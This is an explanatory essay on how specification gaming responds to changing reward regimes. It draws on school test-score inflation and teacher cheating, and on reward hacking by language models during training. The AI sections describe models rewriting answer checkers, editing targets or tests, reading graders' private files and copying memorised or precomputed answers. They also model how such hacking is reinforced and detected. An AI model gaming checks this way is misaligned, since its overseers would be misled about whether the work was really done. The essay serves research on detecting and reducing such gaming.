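# How specification gaming responds over time to changes in reward regimes

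## What specification gaming is and how a reward regime can change

Specification gaming means scoring well on a stated measure without achieving what its designers wanted it to capture. A pupil does this by copying a classmate's homework to get a good mark. In another case, designers wanted a robot-control program to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, but rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, so it learned to flip the block over. Both examples come from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an essay from the AI company DeepMind whose definition of the term is widely used. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law, both from the 1970s, are early statements of the idea that a measure becomes less trustworthy as more decisions depend on it.

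Gaming always happens under some reward regime, meaning what someone measures, what the score earns, how it is checked and what the penalty for gaming is. These regimes change, as when governments attach money to test scores and later take it away, or when AI companies fix the tests they use to train their models. The questions are whether gaming grows when the stakes rise, whether it fades when the reward is removed, and whether it leaves behind strategies that outlast the reward. Schools and public services have decades of relevant records. The records for language models cover only a few years, but researchers can run experiments on models that nobody could run on a school.

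### An example from testing and an example from code

In *Measuring Up*, a book on educational testing, Koretz (2008) imagined an employer who ranks applicants by vocabulary. The employer can't test every word, so he picks 40 of middling difficulty, which is enough for a decent estimate. If someone teaches each applicant those 40 words just before the test, scores rise sharply but vocabularies barely change. The test was sound as long as the 40 words represented thousands of others, and after the lesson they no longer did. Koretz calls this score inflation, meaning that scores rise more than what people know. A teacher who spends the spring on last year's exam questions also inflates scores, but more slowly.

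The coding example comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which builds a small environment around an arithmetic game. The player must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. A language model receives two files, one with the puzzle and a blank for the answer, the other with the code that checks the answer. An honest model fills in the blank. But the model can write to both files, so it can also change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the checker to approve everything. Each attempt gets two scores. The proxy reward $R_{\text{proxy}}$ is 1 if the check passes, and the true reward $R_{\text{true}}$ is 1 if the answer solves the original puzzle. An attempt with $R_{\text{proxy}} = 1$ and $R_{\text{true}} = 0$ is reward hacking.

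Reward hacking is specification gaming by an AI system that exploits a flaw, or loophole, in its training or evaluation reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rewards that miss the designer's intent from environments that permit moves the designer thought impossible. The Lego block is an example of the first, and Countdown-Code, where the model can edit the checker, is an example of the second.

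How common are measures with a loophole? Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave a formal answer. Write $J(\pi)$ for what a policy $\pi$, a complete way of behaving, earns on average. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if some pair of policies satisfies

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

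Suppose an owner values three clean rooms equally but pays a robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns the robot 1 and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 and is worth 2, so the pay favours the worse job. Skalse and colleagues proved that if policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, every pair of rewards is hackable unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies alike. This is a strict standard, because two rewards count as hackable if they rank even one pair of policies in opposite orders, but it suggests that a loophole is nearly always there from the start. The start of gaming then depends on who finds the loophole and whether using it increases their reward.

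### Honest effort and plain error

People can aim at a measure without gaming it. Koretz sorts test preparation into seven kinds. Teaching more effectively, teaching more and working harder produce real learning, within reason, while cheating produces none. Reallocation, alignment and coaching can produce real learning or inflated scores. Reallocation moves lesson time towards what the test covers, which inflates scores only if the neglected material also matters. Koretz considers alignment, the policy of matching tests and lessons to a common curriculum, to be reallocation. He had already argued in *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (Koretz, 2005) that alignment cannot by itself prevent inflation.

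Coaching trains pupils on incidental features of the test. *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* (Koretz and Béguin, 2010) cites a preparation book for a Massachusetts exam. Questions on Pythagoras' theorem usually had whole-number answers, so the book advised pupils to use the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13. A pupil who does this scores well on questions about a theorem they may not understand. Koretz's "acid test" for such cases is whether the gain carries over to other measures of the same subject and to life outside school. This criterion doesn't depend on motive, so a teacher can inflate scores in good faith.

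Researchers define hacking by coding models in different ways. Many training tasks come from real software projects: the model sees the code from before a repair and must produce the repair. Git, the system that stores a project's past versions, may still contain the later fix. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, counts it as honest work if the model finds the fix through a routine look at the whole history or remembers it from training data, but counts searching git's raw storage for deleted versions as hacking. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts editing the test files as hacking whatever the outcome, but not reading them. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, flags any reading of the grader's private files. Rates from such studies are not comparable, and a trend over time is meaningful only if the definition stays the same.

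Plain error is harder to rule out. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding models 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests that check each feature separately and hidden tests that use the same features in combination. They define the "reward hacking gap" as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one, $\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$, and interpret any positive gap as gaming. That conclusion seems premature, because weaker models had larger gaps and many failures involved features that worked alone but broke together, as also happens with ordinary bugs. At the other extreme, one model wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the test inputs in a table of memorised answers, which nobody would do by mistake. The gap doesn't distinguish between these cases, so telling them apart requires looking at the code. When Khalifa and colleagues moved to standard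 coding problems, they had a second model inspect the code and flag a solution only if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers designed to pass them.

### How a model learns from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by trial and error. The model makes a rollout, one complete attempt at a task, which for a coding model may include reading files, running commands and writing a program. A grader gives the rollout a numerical score, the reward. The training software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This cycle repeats many times.

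The method that Khalifa and colleagues used compares several rollouts of the same task. Suppose a model attempts a hard puzzle eight times, fails honestly seven times and once rewrites the checker. The rewards are seven 0s and a 1, which average 0.125. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the update pushes the model towards the hack with a strength of 0.875 and away from each honest failure with a strength of 0.125. A correct answer would get the same push as the hack, so, as Gui puts it, training reinforces a behaviour that violates the intent behind the reward just as it would reinforce a real solution. But if all eight attempts fail honestly, the comparison gives the model nothing to learn from, so it doesn't learn to use a loophole that no rollout has hit, however large the loophole is.

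A released model usually has fixed weights. Its behaviour can still vary with its instructions or surroundings, but a good or bad score has no effect on it beyond the session. Some models are still trained after release. Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, retrains one on signals from its users' behaviour and says it produces a new version every five hours.

### Five ways a regime can change

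People say that an incentive has "lapsed" when quite different things have happened. At least five changes need separate treatment:

1. Stakes rise. A state that has given a test for years starts to close schools with low scores. In model training, the developer gives a test suite more weight in the reward.
2. Stakes go, but someone still records the measure. A state ends its sanctions and keeps publishing the scores. The nearest case for a model is a benchmark run after release, where the score exists but no longer moves the weights.
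3. The measure goes altogether. The exam ends, or the developer takes the task out of training.
4. A new measure replaces the old one while the stakes remain, as when a state buys a different test.
5. Someone closes the loophole or punishes gaming. The measure and the stakes stay as they were.

A government can repeal the penalties attached to a test and still leave much of the pressure on teachers in place. Koretz told Tes, an education magazine, that a test can be high-stakes without formal sanctions if teachers think the scores are what will matter for them.

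American states often replace their tests. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) checked whether state tests in reading and mathematics kept comparable scales over successive two-year periods. About three quarters did from 2009 to 2011, and again from 2011 to 2013. Only 17 per cent did from 2013 to 2015, when many states adopted tests for the new Common Core curriculum standards.

AI developers routinely close loopholes. *Maco-RL* (2026), an account of training models on mixed tasks, reports that models copied existing fixes from git history and leftover build files. The developers deleted the leaks and protected the test files from editing. If gaming falls after a repair like that, it isn't evidence that gaming fades without an incentive, because the incentive is still there. Punishing gaming is another kind of change, because it leaves the loophole open to a model that expects to go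 undetected.

### Detecting gaming over time

The main tool is an audit measure, a second measure of the same goal that carries no reward. For American schools it is usually the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test that samples pupils in each state. Koretz and Béguin say it is chosen because it is broad and schools rarely prepare for it. Hidden tests serve a similar purpose for code. The table below uses invented numbers and assumes that the rewarded test and the audit test cover the same knowledge on the same scale.

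| Year | Regime | Rewarded test | Audit test | Total gain since year 0 | Real gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No stakes | 50 | 50 | – | – | – |
| 1 | Stakes attached | 56 | 52 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | Same stakes | 62 | 54 | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| 5 | Stakes removed, test still given | 59 | 54 | 9 | 4 | 5 |

By year 3, the rewarded score has risen 12 points. Pupils would have gained 4 of those points on any fair test of the subject, but they gained the other 8 only on this test.

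Real audits are harder to interpret. Jacob, in *Test-Based Accountability and Student Achievement*, defines inflation as gains on high-stakes exams that outpace gains on low-stakes ones, which makes it measurable but counts every divergence as inflation. reardon and colleagues found that between 2009 and 2024, excluding the pandemic years, state scores rose on average about 0.05 standard deviations more per two-year period than NAEP scores. The difference ranged from almost zero in 2011–13 to 0.085 in 2013–15. They don't call all of it inflation, because state tests follow the state's own curriculum and some of the extra gain may be real learning that NAEP misses. Koretz and Béguin add that NAEP covers only three grades, and not every year, and that pupils may not try hard on a test without consequences, though this matters less for trends than for levels. They proposed placing unfamiliar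 audit questions inside the high-stakes test. Three trials in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* had some success with this in mathematics.

Gaming can show up in the distribution of scores when the reward depends on a cutoff. Suppose the pass mark is 65 and, judging by the rest of the distribution, about 1,000 pupils should get each mark near it. If 400 score 64 and 1,600 score 65, someone has probably moved 600 pupils over the pass mark. Extra teaching for borderline pupils would also raise scores, but is unlikely to do so this precisely. New York's Regents examinations, which pupils take to graduate from high school, are a well-known case of this bunching. An analyst can see it without an audit test and track it year by year through a change of regime. However, the method cannot detect coaching that raises everyone's score by a few points.

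Models can be checked more directly, by removing the loophole and seeing whether the answer still passes. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with planted flaws. In one version the problem's ID number gave away the answer, and in another the grader accepted any negative number. To find out which answers depended on the ID number, they changed it to give away a wrong answer and checked which responses then failed. To test for use of the faulty grader, they marked the same answers again with a sound grader. Reading the models' written reasoning was a poor substitute for these tests, since some models worked through the problem normally and added a minus sign at the end.

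Rerunning the whole task can also show whether the model was able to do the work. In one of Thaman's cases, OpenAI's o3 model found a file of precomputed answers and copied them out in two steps, while an honest solution takes about eight. When the file was out of reach, the same model solved the task properly. Researchers can't rerun a school year without the bonus, so they have to rely on audits and comparisons for evidence about people.

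### What would answer the three questions

If gaming rises with stakes, the gap between the rewarded measure and the audit measure should widen after the stakes increase, and by more than in similar places where the stakes did not increase. A higher rewarded score alone does not show that gaming increased, because honest effort also responds to rewards. For a model, the corresponding measure is the share of rollouts that fail the loophole-removal test at successive points in training.

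Fading is easiest to observe when the stakes are removed but the measure stays in use. In the invented table, inflation falls from 8 points to 5 after year 3. If the state had abolished the test, there would be no year 5 score to compare. A drop in scores when a new test replaces the old one is also ambiguous, because preparation for the old test may be as intense as before but useless on the new one.

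The remaining 5 points might reflect a lasting strategy, with teachers drilling old questions out of habit, or pressure that never fully went away. Better evidence of a lasting strategy would be gaming that continues where the score earns nothing (persistence), returns faster than it first appeared once the reward is back (relearning), or takes another form after someone blocks the original one (displacement). A released model that still hacks is weak evidence, because its weights are fixed and it had no chance to unlearn the behavior. The informative experiment is to keep training the model under a repaired reward, count the updates until the hacking stops, then restore the flaw and count the updates until the hacking returns.

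## Two explanations of gaming and what each predicts

Whether gaming fades after a reward ends depends on why people or models were gaming. They may weigh the benefits of gaming against its drawbacks, in which case they should stop once the drawbacks are greater. Or past rewards may have made gaming a habit, which can continue after those rewards end. Each explanation can be written as a simple equation, and the two equations give different predictions for several of the regime changes listed above. We can't use Campbell's law or Goodhart's law to choose between them, because both laws describe only what happens as pressure on a measure increases.

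### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Campbell's law is that the more officials use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is on people to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity they wanted to monitor. Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. In Chicago, people distrusted the voting figures, which had elaborate safeguards, and trusted the census, which had few. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long decided who got jobs and money, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. In Texarkana, private contractors whose pay depended on pupils' test gains taught them the answers to questions on the final test.

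In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the money supply, and each tended to pick the measure that had tracked incomes most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that any steady pattern in the statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers start using it to control something. In a later account, reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" with no deeper analysis behind it. He adds that authorities often want to show that they met their target, and may therefore overlook manipulation. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

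Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often the collapse happens in small simulated worlds such as grids and trees. They drew pairs of rewards at random, treated one as the true goal, and had a program optimise blends of the two, as proxies, with increasing force. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments the true reward rose at first and then fell. In the others, optimising the proxy harder never reduced the true reward. The percentage depends on the worlds and rewards they sampled, so it isn't an estimate for schools or language models, but it does suggest that the collapse is a tendency, as Goodhart's "tend to" implies, rather than a certainty.

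### Gaming as a choice with costs and benefits

The standard economic account comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. Their leading example is a teacher with two tasks, basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. Write $t_1$ and $t_2$ for the effort that goes into each, $C(t_1, t_2)$ for what this effort costs the teacher, and $\alpha_i$ for the pay per unit of task $i$. The teacher adds effort to a task until the last unit costs as much as it earns:

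$$\alpha_i = \frac{\partial C}{\partial t_i}.$$

Tying pay to the test raises $\alpha_1$, and the teacher puts more effort into basic skills. If the two tasks compete for the same hours, each hour spent on higher-order thinking now means giving up more pay, so the teacher cuts back on it. If the tasks support each other, the bonus raises both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider the extreme case where all effort comes from a single pool and one task can't be measured. Any bonus for the measured task, however small, then draws all the effort to it. An employer who needs both tasks done may therefore do best to pay a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay, so the fixed wage doesn't lead to idleness.

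The same reasoning applies to tricks that produce nothing of value, and Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a South Carolina teacher who, in 1989, passed pupils the answers to a state test to improve a performance rating. A simple version for such tricks has a single quantity, the amount of gaming $g$. Gaming brings in $s \cdot g$, where $s$ is the stakes, and costs $c g^2/2$, which grows faster than $g$ because each further bit is harder to do or to hide. The best amount maximises

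$$s g - \tfrac{1}{2} c g^2, \quad \text{which gives} \quad g = \frac{s}{c}.$$

With $c = 2$, stakes of 8 produce 4 units of gaming, stakes of 4 produce 2, and stakes of zero produce none. Gaming changes immediately and in proportion to the stakes, and what happened last year has no effect. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, behavior doesn't depend on the past either. They had shown earlier that even when the agent works continuously and can observe results along the way, an efficient contract has the agent supply constant effort regardless of what has already happened.

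*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies the multitask model to AI systems. It assumes that a system acts as if it gave each measured quality a weight of $\lambda r + (1-\lambda)w$, where $r$ is the quality's weight in the reward, $w$ is its true value, and $\lambda$ is how strongly the reward drives behaviour. An unmeasured quality gets only $(1-\lambda)w$. If two qualities each have $w = 1$ and each grows as the square root of the effort spent on it, the best split of effort is 50:50. But if only one is measured and $\lambda = 0.5$, the system puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality when $r = 1$, and about 94% when $r = 3$. As $r$ goes to zero, the split returns to 50:50.

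Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium" rather than a bug that developers can fix. That follows if the evaluation always misses something and $\lambda$ is above zero, but developers can change how much the evaluation misses and the value of $\lambda$, which together determine how bad the hacking gets. More importantly for changing regimes, the analysis covers a single period and leaves learning and adaptation to future work, so the instant return to 50:50 is built into the model and is not a finding.

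### What changes when a trick has to be discovered

Teachers have to discover a way to game a test before they can use it. *The Consequences of Using One Assessment System To Pursue Two Objectives* (Neal 2013) explains why school tests nearly always offer one. To compare this year's pupils with last year's, test developers need some questions whose difficulty they already know, so they reuse them. In many testing systems, a fifth or more of the questions also appeared the year before. This does no harm until teachers stand to gain from the scores, when they have a reason to get hold of old papers and drill the answers. Finding the papers and working out which questions recur is largely a one-time job, but the drilling takes up lesson time every year.

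Call the one-time cost $F$ and the yearly running cost $k$, and let gaming bring in $s$ each year. A teacher who considers one year at a time will start only if

$$s > k + F,$$

because the first year has to cover both costs. Afterwards $F$ is spent and doesn't come back, so the teacher carries on until $s < k$. With $k = 2$ and $F = 5$, gaming starts when the stakes go above 7 and stops when they drop below 2. The next table follows one teacher through five years, with the simple rule $g = s/2$ for comparison.

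| Year | Stakes | Amount of gaming under g = s/2 | Does the teacher game, with a discovery cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | No |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | Yes, if the teacher still remembers the trick |

The stakes are 5 in years 1, 3 and 5, but the teacher games only in the years after the discovery. Cutting the stakes from 8 to 5 is too small a change to stop the gaming, but a cut to 1 stops it immediately. An evaluator who compared year 1 with year 3 might miss this and conclude that the cut to 5 had failed.

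Economists call this dependence on the past hysteresis and have modeled it in firms that enter and leave markets. In *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (Dixit, 1989), prices move at random and entering a market costs money that the firm can't recover. An idle firm waits to enter until the price is well above its running costs. An active firm tolerates some losses before it quits, since prices may recover and it would have to pay to get back in. Dixit found a substantial gap between the prices that trigger entry and exit even when the entry cost was small, and *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that the gap tends to widen as the sunk cost grows. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) counts gathering information about a new market among these costs, and this is probably the closest match to finding a loophole.

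Unlike Dixit's firm, the teacher in the table doesn't look ahead. A teacher who expects the stakes to last five years can spread the discovery cost over them, at 1 a year, and will start gaming above 3 instead of 7. So people should game a permanent scheme at lower stakes than a one-year pilot. A firm that leaves must pay the entry cost again to return, but a teacher who stops gaming still knows the trick and will resume as soon as the stakes pass 2. That knowledge stops being useful if the teacher retires or the state buys a different test.

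Penalties also work differently before and after the discovery. Suppose the stakes are 8, and a teacher who games has a 5 per cent chance of a fine of 30. The expected fine is 1.5, which reduces the value of gaming to 6.5. That reduction is just enough to deter a teacher who has not yet found the trick. A colleague who already knows it will game for as little as 2, so the fine has no effect on them.

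### Gaming as reinforced behaviour

The cost-benefit models assume that someone compares payoffs and picks the best. Reinforcement learning needs no such comparison, because it simply makes whatever scored well more likely. Suppose a model meets the same task again and again and either games it, with probability $p$, or works honestly. Gaming earns $R_g$ on average and honest work earns $R_h$, so the model's average reward is

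$$J = p R_g + (1-p) R_h.$$

Training adjusts the log-odds of gaming, $L = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, a scale on which 50 per cent is 0, 1 per cent is about −4.6 and 99 per cent is about 4.6. Assume that each step moves $L$ in whichever direction raises $J$, by an amount proportional to how steeply $J$ rises. A small increase in $L$ raises $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, and each unit of $p$ adds $R_g - R_h$ to the reward. With a learning rate $\eta$, this gives

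$$\frac{dL}{dt} = \eta \, p(1-p)\,(R_g - R_h).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ arises because the model learns from the contrast between gaming and honest attempts, so it needs some of each. In groups of eight rollouts, a trick the model uses 10 per cent of the time appears in 57 per cent of groups, but one it uses 1 per cent of the time appears in only 8 per cent.

If the rewards are equal, $R_g - R_h$ is zero and nothing changes. A model that games in 90 per cent of attempts continues to do so whether both behaviours earn full marks or both earn nothing, so removing all reward does not make it game less. For a person, $R_g$ and $R_h$ should include the effort involved, so a person would slowly use a laborious trick less often even if neither behaviour were rewarded. Real training is also noisy. *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) treats the same two-choice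 problem with random rewards and finds that the reward gap still supplies the useful signal, while noise can distort the path of learning and slow it down.

Next, suppose a developer penalises gaming so that it earns 1 less than honest work. Rearranging the equation and adding up the time spent at each value of $L$, with $\eta = 1$ and a reward gap of 1 in either direction, shows that moving from $L_0$ to $L_1$ takes

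$$T = \left| H(L_1) - H(L_0) \right|, \quad \text{where} \quad H(L) = 2L + e^{L} - e^{-L}.$$

Reducing gaming from 90 to 50 per cent takes 13.3 time units. Reducing it from 99 to 50 per cent takes 108.2, because at 99 per cent there are hardly any honest attempts for training to reinforce. Doubling the penalty halves both times, so starting from 99 per cent still takes about eight times as long.

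The same arithmetic gives the time a suppressed trick takes to return. Suppose the developer has suppressed the trick and then accidentally restores the flaw it exploits, so that gaming earns 1 more than honest work. At 10 per cent gaming, $L = -2.197$ and $H = -13.3$. At 1 per cent, $L = -4.595$ and $H = -108.2$. Since $H$ is zero at 50 per cent, gaming returns to 50 per cent after 13.3 time units if it was suppressed to 10 per cent, and after 108.2, about eight times as long, if it was suppressed to 1 per cent.

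Reducing gaming to very low levels takes much longer, though. Getting from 50 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes about 1,013 time units, and gaming never reaches zero. *A Short Note on Soft-max and Policy Gradients in Bandits Problems* (2020) derives a matching result for choices among many options, where the probability of picking a worse option shrinks no faster than in proportion to $1/t$.

In the two-choice equation, relearning a suppressed trick takes exactly as long as suppressing it did, if the reward gap is the same size. The trick returns faster than the model first learned it only if suppression left it more common than it was at the start, for example if it began at 1 per cent and suppression only brought it down to 10 per cent.

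These numbers depend on the learning rule. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares softmax policy gradient, the rule behind the equation above, with the replicator equation from evolutionary theory, in which a behaviour spreads when it earns more than average. For two choices, the log-odds under the replicator equation change at the rate $R_g - R_h$, without the factor $p(1-p)$. Equal rewards still leave behaviour where it is, but a return to 50 per cent now takes 2.2 time units from 10 per cent and 4.6 from 1 per cent, so the ratio between the two times falls from eight to about two. Language-model training often rescales rewards within each group of rollouts, which changes the speeds again.

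Hennes and colleagues tested the difference in a game where the rewards change partway through. A learner picks heads or tails and wins if its choice matches the opponent's. The opponent plays heads for the first 40 per cent of the rounds, then tails. The learner also has a third option that always loses. The policy-gradient learner fell further and further behind the best fixed choice as the game got longer, while Hedge, a rule closely related to the replicator equation, stayed within a roughly constant distance of it. When the opponent switched, the policy-gradient learner had almost stopped choosing tails, so it was slow to return to it.

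The replicator equation may better describe people's habits. The economist John Cross proposed a model in which a person becomes more likely to repeat an action in proportion to the reward it just brought. Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that this rule follows the replicator equation when the steps are small. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) uses their theorem to connect game theory with reinforcement learning. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) derives the same equation, apart from a change of speed, from another well-known model of human learning. A teacher who has drilled old questions for ten years may be repeating what worked without calculating anything.

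### Where the predictions differ

Both explanations are simplified. The cost-benefit explanation assumes that people know the payoffs and respond to them immediately. The learning equation has only two choices and one task, so it can't describe a habit that spreads to new tasks, or a language model that infers from its instructions what a grader will accept. Such a language model might behave more like the calculating teacher. Both explanations can also be true of the same person at different times.

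The two explanations' predictions differ most clearly when the stakes are zero. A calculating teacher then stops gaming if it takes any continuing effort, even if the method was hard to discover. A habit of gaming persists as long as honest work earns no more than gaming. Gaming that persists at lower but still positive stakes is weaker evidence of habit, since the effort of discovery could also explain it. The table gives the predictions for each regime change, and its cost-benefit column accounts for the effort of discovery.

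| Regime change | Gaming as a cost-benefit choice | Gaming as reinforced behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes rise | Nothing happens until stakes exceed k + F, then gaming starts at once | Gaming grows if it earns more than honest work, slowly while it is rare; a trick that nobody has tried doesn't grow |
| Stakes go, but someone still records the measure | Gaming stops, unless informal pressure is still worth more than k | Gaming continues at its old rate if both behaviours now earn the same |
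| The measure goes altogether | Gaming stops; if the same test returns, it restarts at lower stakes than the first time | There is nothing to game and nothing to unlearn; if the task returns, so does the old rate of gaming |
| A new measure replaces the old one and the stakes remain | The old trick stops; new gaming starts if stakes cover the cost of finding a new trick | The old trick fades gradually if it now earns less than honest work; a new one grows once someone happens on it |
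| Someone closes the loophole or punishes gaming | Gaming stops at once if its value falls below k; people look for another trick if stakes cover the search | Gaming falls slowly if entrenched; if the loophole reopens, it returns sooner the less training had suppressed it |

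## When stakes rise: schools, hospitals and job-training agencies

The best test of whether gaming grows with the stakes is a case where officials attached rewards or penalties to a measure already in use. Chicago's schools are the closest example. They had given the same exam for years before it counted for much, and their pupils also took a second exam that can serve as an audit measure.

### Chicago after 1996

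The exam was the Iowa Test of Basic Skills (ITBS), a commercial multiple-choice test that teachers and parents had mostly used to see how a child was getting on. In 1996 Paul Vallas, the new head of the district, attached consequences to the scores for both schools and pupils. A school went on probation if fewer than 15 per cent of its pupils reached the national norm in reading, and if it didn't improve, the district could dismiss or reassign its staff. Pupils in grades three, six and eight needed a minimum score in reading and mathematics to move up. In 1997 nearly half of the third graders subject to the rule missed that score, and after summer school and a second attempt about a fifth of third graders had to repeat the year.

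Jacob (2002), in *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, used pupils' backgrounds, earlier scores and the trend up to 1996 to predict how later year groups would have done without the policy. By 2000, actual scores were about 0.30 standard deviations above the prediction in mathematics and 0.20 above it in reading. These gains are big, given that a Tennessee experiment that cut classes from 22 pupils to 15 raised scores by about 0.20. They also seem specific to Chicago, because scores in other large Midwestern cities had moved with Chicago's until 1996 and then stayed roughly flat.

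The new policy did not use the second exam, which was run by the state of Illinois. Chicago's scores on it were already rising before 1996, and in grades three and six they kept rising at about the same pace afterward. After allowing for the earlier trend, Jacob estimated that the policy slightly lowered scores on the state exam. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that nearly all of the ITBS gain was score inflation.

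The comparison could exaggerate the inflation, however. Until about 1995, Chicago's teachers may have worried mainly about the state exam, since newspapers used it to compare schools and the district paid little attention to the ITBS. If teachers shifted their preparation from the state exam to the ITBS after 1996, state scores would have risen more slowly even if pupils were learning more.

Jacob also looked at which questions pupils improved on. Chicago used the same version of the ITBS in 1994, 1996 and 1998, so he could compare answers to identical questions. In mathematics, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points on computation and number concepts, but by only 1.7 points on estimation, reading data and word problems. The ITBS has more plain computation than the state exam, so teachers seem to have shifted lesson time towards what the ITBS covered.

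In reading, by contrast, pupils improved about equally on every type of question, but they gained 6.7 points on the last fifth of the test and 3.6 on the first fifth, probably because they had started trying until the end. Extra guessing can explain only 10 to 15 per cent of the ITBS gains. Trying harder raises a score without adding to what a pupil knows, so it would count as inflation in an audit. But it's odd to call it gaming, because the earlier scores of pupils who gave up halfway had been too low.

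By 1998 the share of pupils in special education, whose scores often didn't count, had risen by 1 to 3 percentage points, mostly in the weakest schools. Scores in mathematics and reading rose two to four times as much as scores in science and social studies, which carried no stakes.

A pass mark also gives schools a reason to concentrate on pupils who are close to it. Derek Neal and Diane Schanzenbach tested this in *Left Behind by Design* (2010). They studied two increases in stakes in Chicago, the 1996 policy and the federal No Child Left Behind Act, which attached consequences to the state exam in 2002. They compared pupils who took each exam shortly after the change with earlier pupils who had started from similar scores. Both times, pupils in the middle of the range gained noticeably and the weakest pupils did not. The required standard differed between grades and years, and the gains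 tended to follow it. A borderline pupil who passes after extra teaching may well have learned something, but the school is gaming its overall pass rate, which can rise a lot while the children furthest behind get no extra help.

### Teachers who changed the answers

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt searched the same Chicago records for outright cheating. A teacher who corrects pupils' answer sheets leaves two traces. The class's scores jump and then rise unusually little, or fall, the following year, and many pupils give identical answers to consecutive questions. The two signs are almost unrelated in ordinary classrooms, so finding both in more classrooms than chance would predict is evidence of cheating. Jacob and Levitt estimated that cheating happened in 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. This is probably too low, because their method caught only 4 per cent of cases when they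 simulated a teacher who corrects three answers for a quarter of the class.

In 2002 the district let them check the method by retesting more than 100 classrooms under supervision, a few weeks after the real exam. The classes they most suspected had gained 28.8 points in reading since the previous spring on the official exam, but only 12.6 on the retest. Classes with large gains and normal answer patterns showed similar gains on both tests, 20.6 points on the exam and 21.1 on the retest.

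The 1996 policy increased cheating in classrooms with low earlier scores. Using their strictest definition of cheating, Jacob and Levitt flagged an average of 1.1 per cent of classrooms on any one subject test. In a class whose earlier scores were one standard deviation below the mean, probation added about 0.43 percentage points to the rate of cheating and the promotion rule added about 0.65. Together, these increases roughly equal the average rate. Cheating did not change significantly in classes one standard deviation above the mean or in classrooms as a whole.

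Few strong classes were in schools at risk of probation, so their teachers had little to gain. Even in the weak schools, the incentive was modest by later standards. The district did not replace the staff of any elementary school on probation in those years, and the promotion rule did not directly affect teachers' pay.

Teachers also cheated less when cheating was harder, as the cost-benefit explanation predicts. Those with two grades in one room, who would have had to alter answers on two different exams, were 65 per cent less likely to cheat. Those who supervised their own pupils' exam were about 50 per cent more likely to cheat. But by Jacob and Levitt's estimate, the increase in cheating explained only a tiny share of the rise in Chicago's test scores.

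### Kentucky and Texas against the national test

Kentucky introduced a new state test in the early 1990s, with financial rewards and sanctions for schools. Koretz (2015) summarises the results in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*. After two years, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP, the federal sample test. In mathematics, Koretz and Sheila Barron found in 1998 that gains over three years were roughly four times as large on the state test as on NAEP, in both fourth and eighth grade. Differences in content are a weak explanation for these gaps, because the legislature required the state test to follow NAEP's frameworks.

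*Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996) reported a survey in which Kentucky's teachers credited the first gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills. Familiarity makes it harder to attribute the gains to the stakes, because scores tend to jump in the second year of any new exam. Kentucky introduced the test and the stakes at about the same time, so some of its gain of three quarters of a standard deviation would probably have appeared without the stakes.

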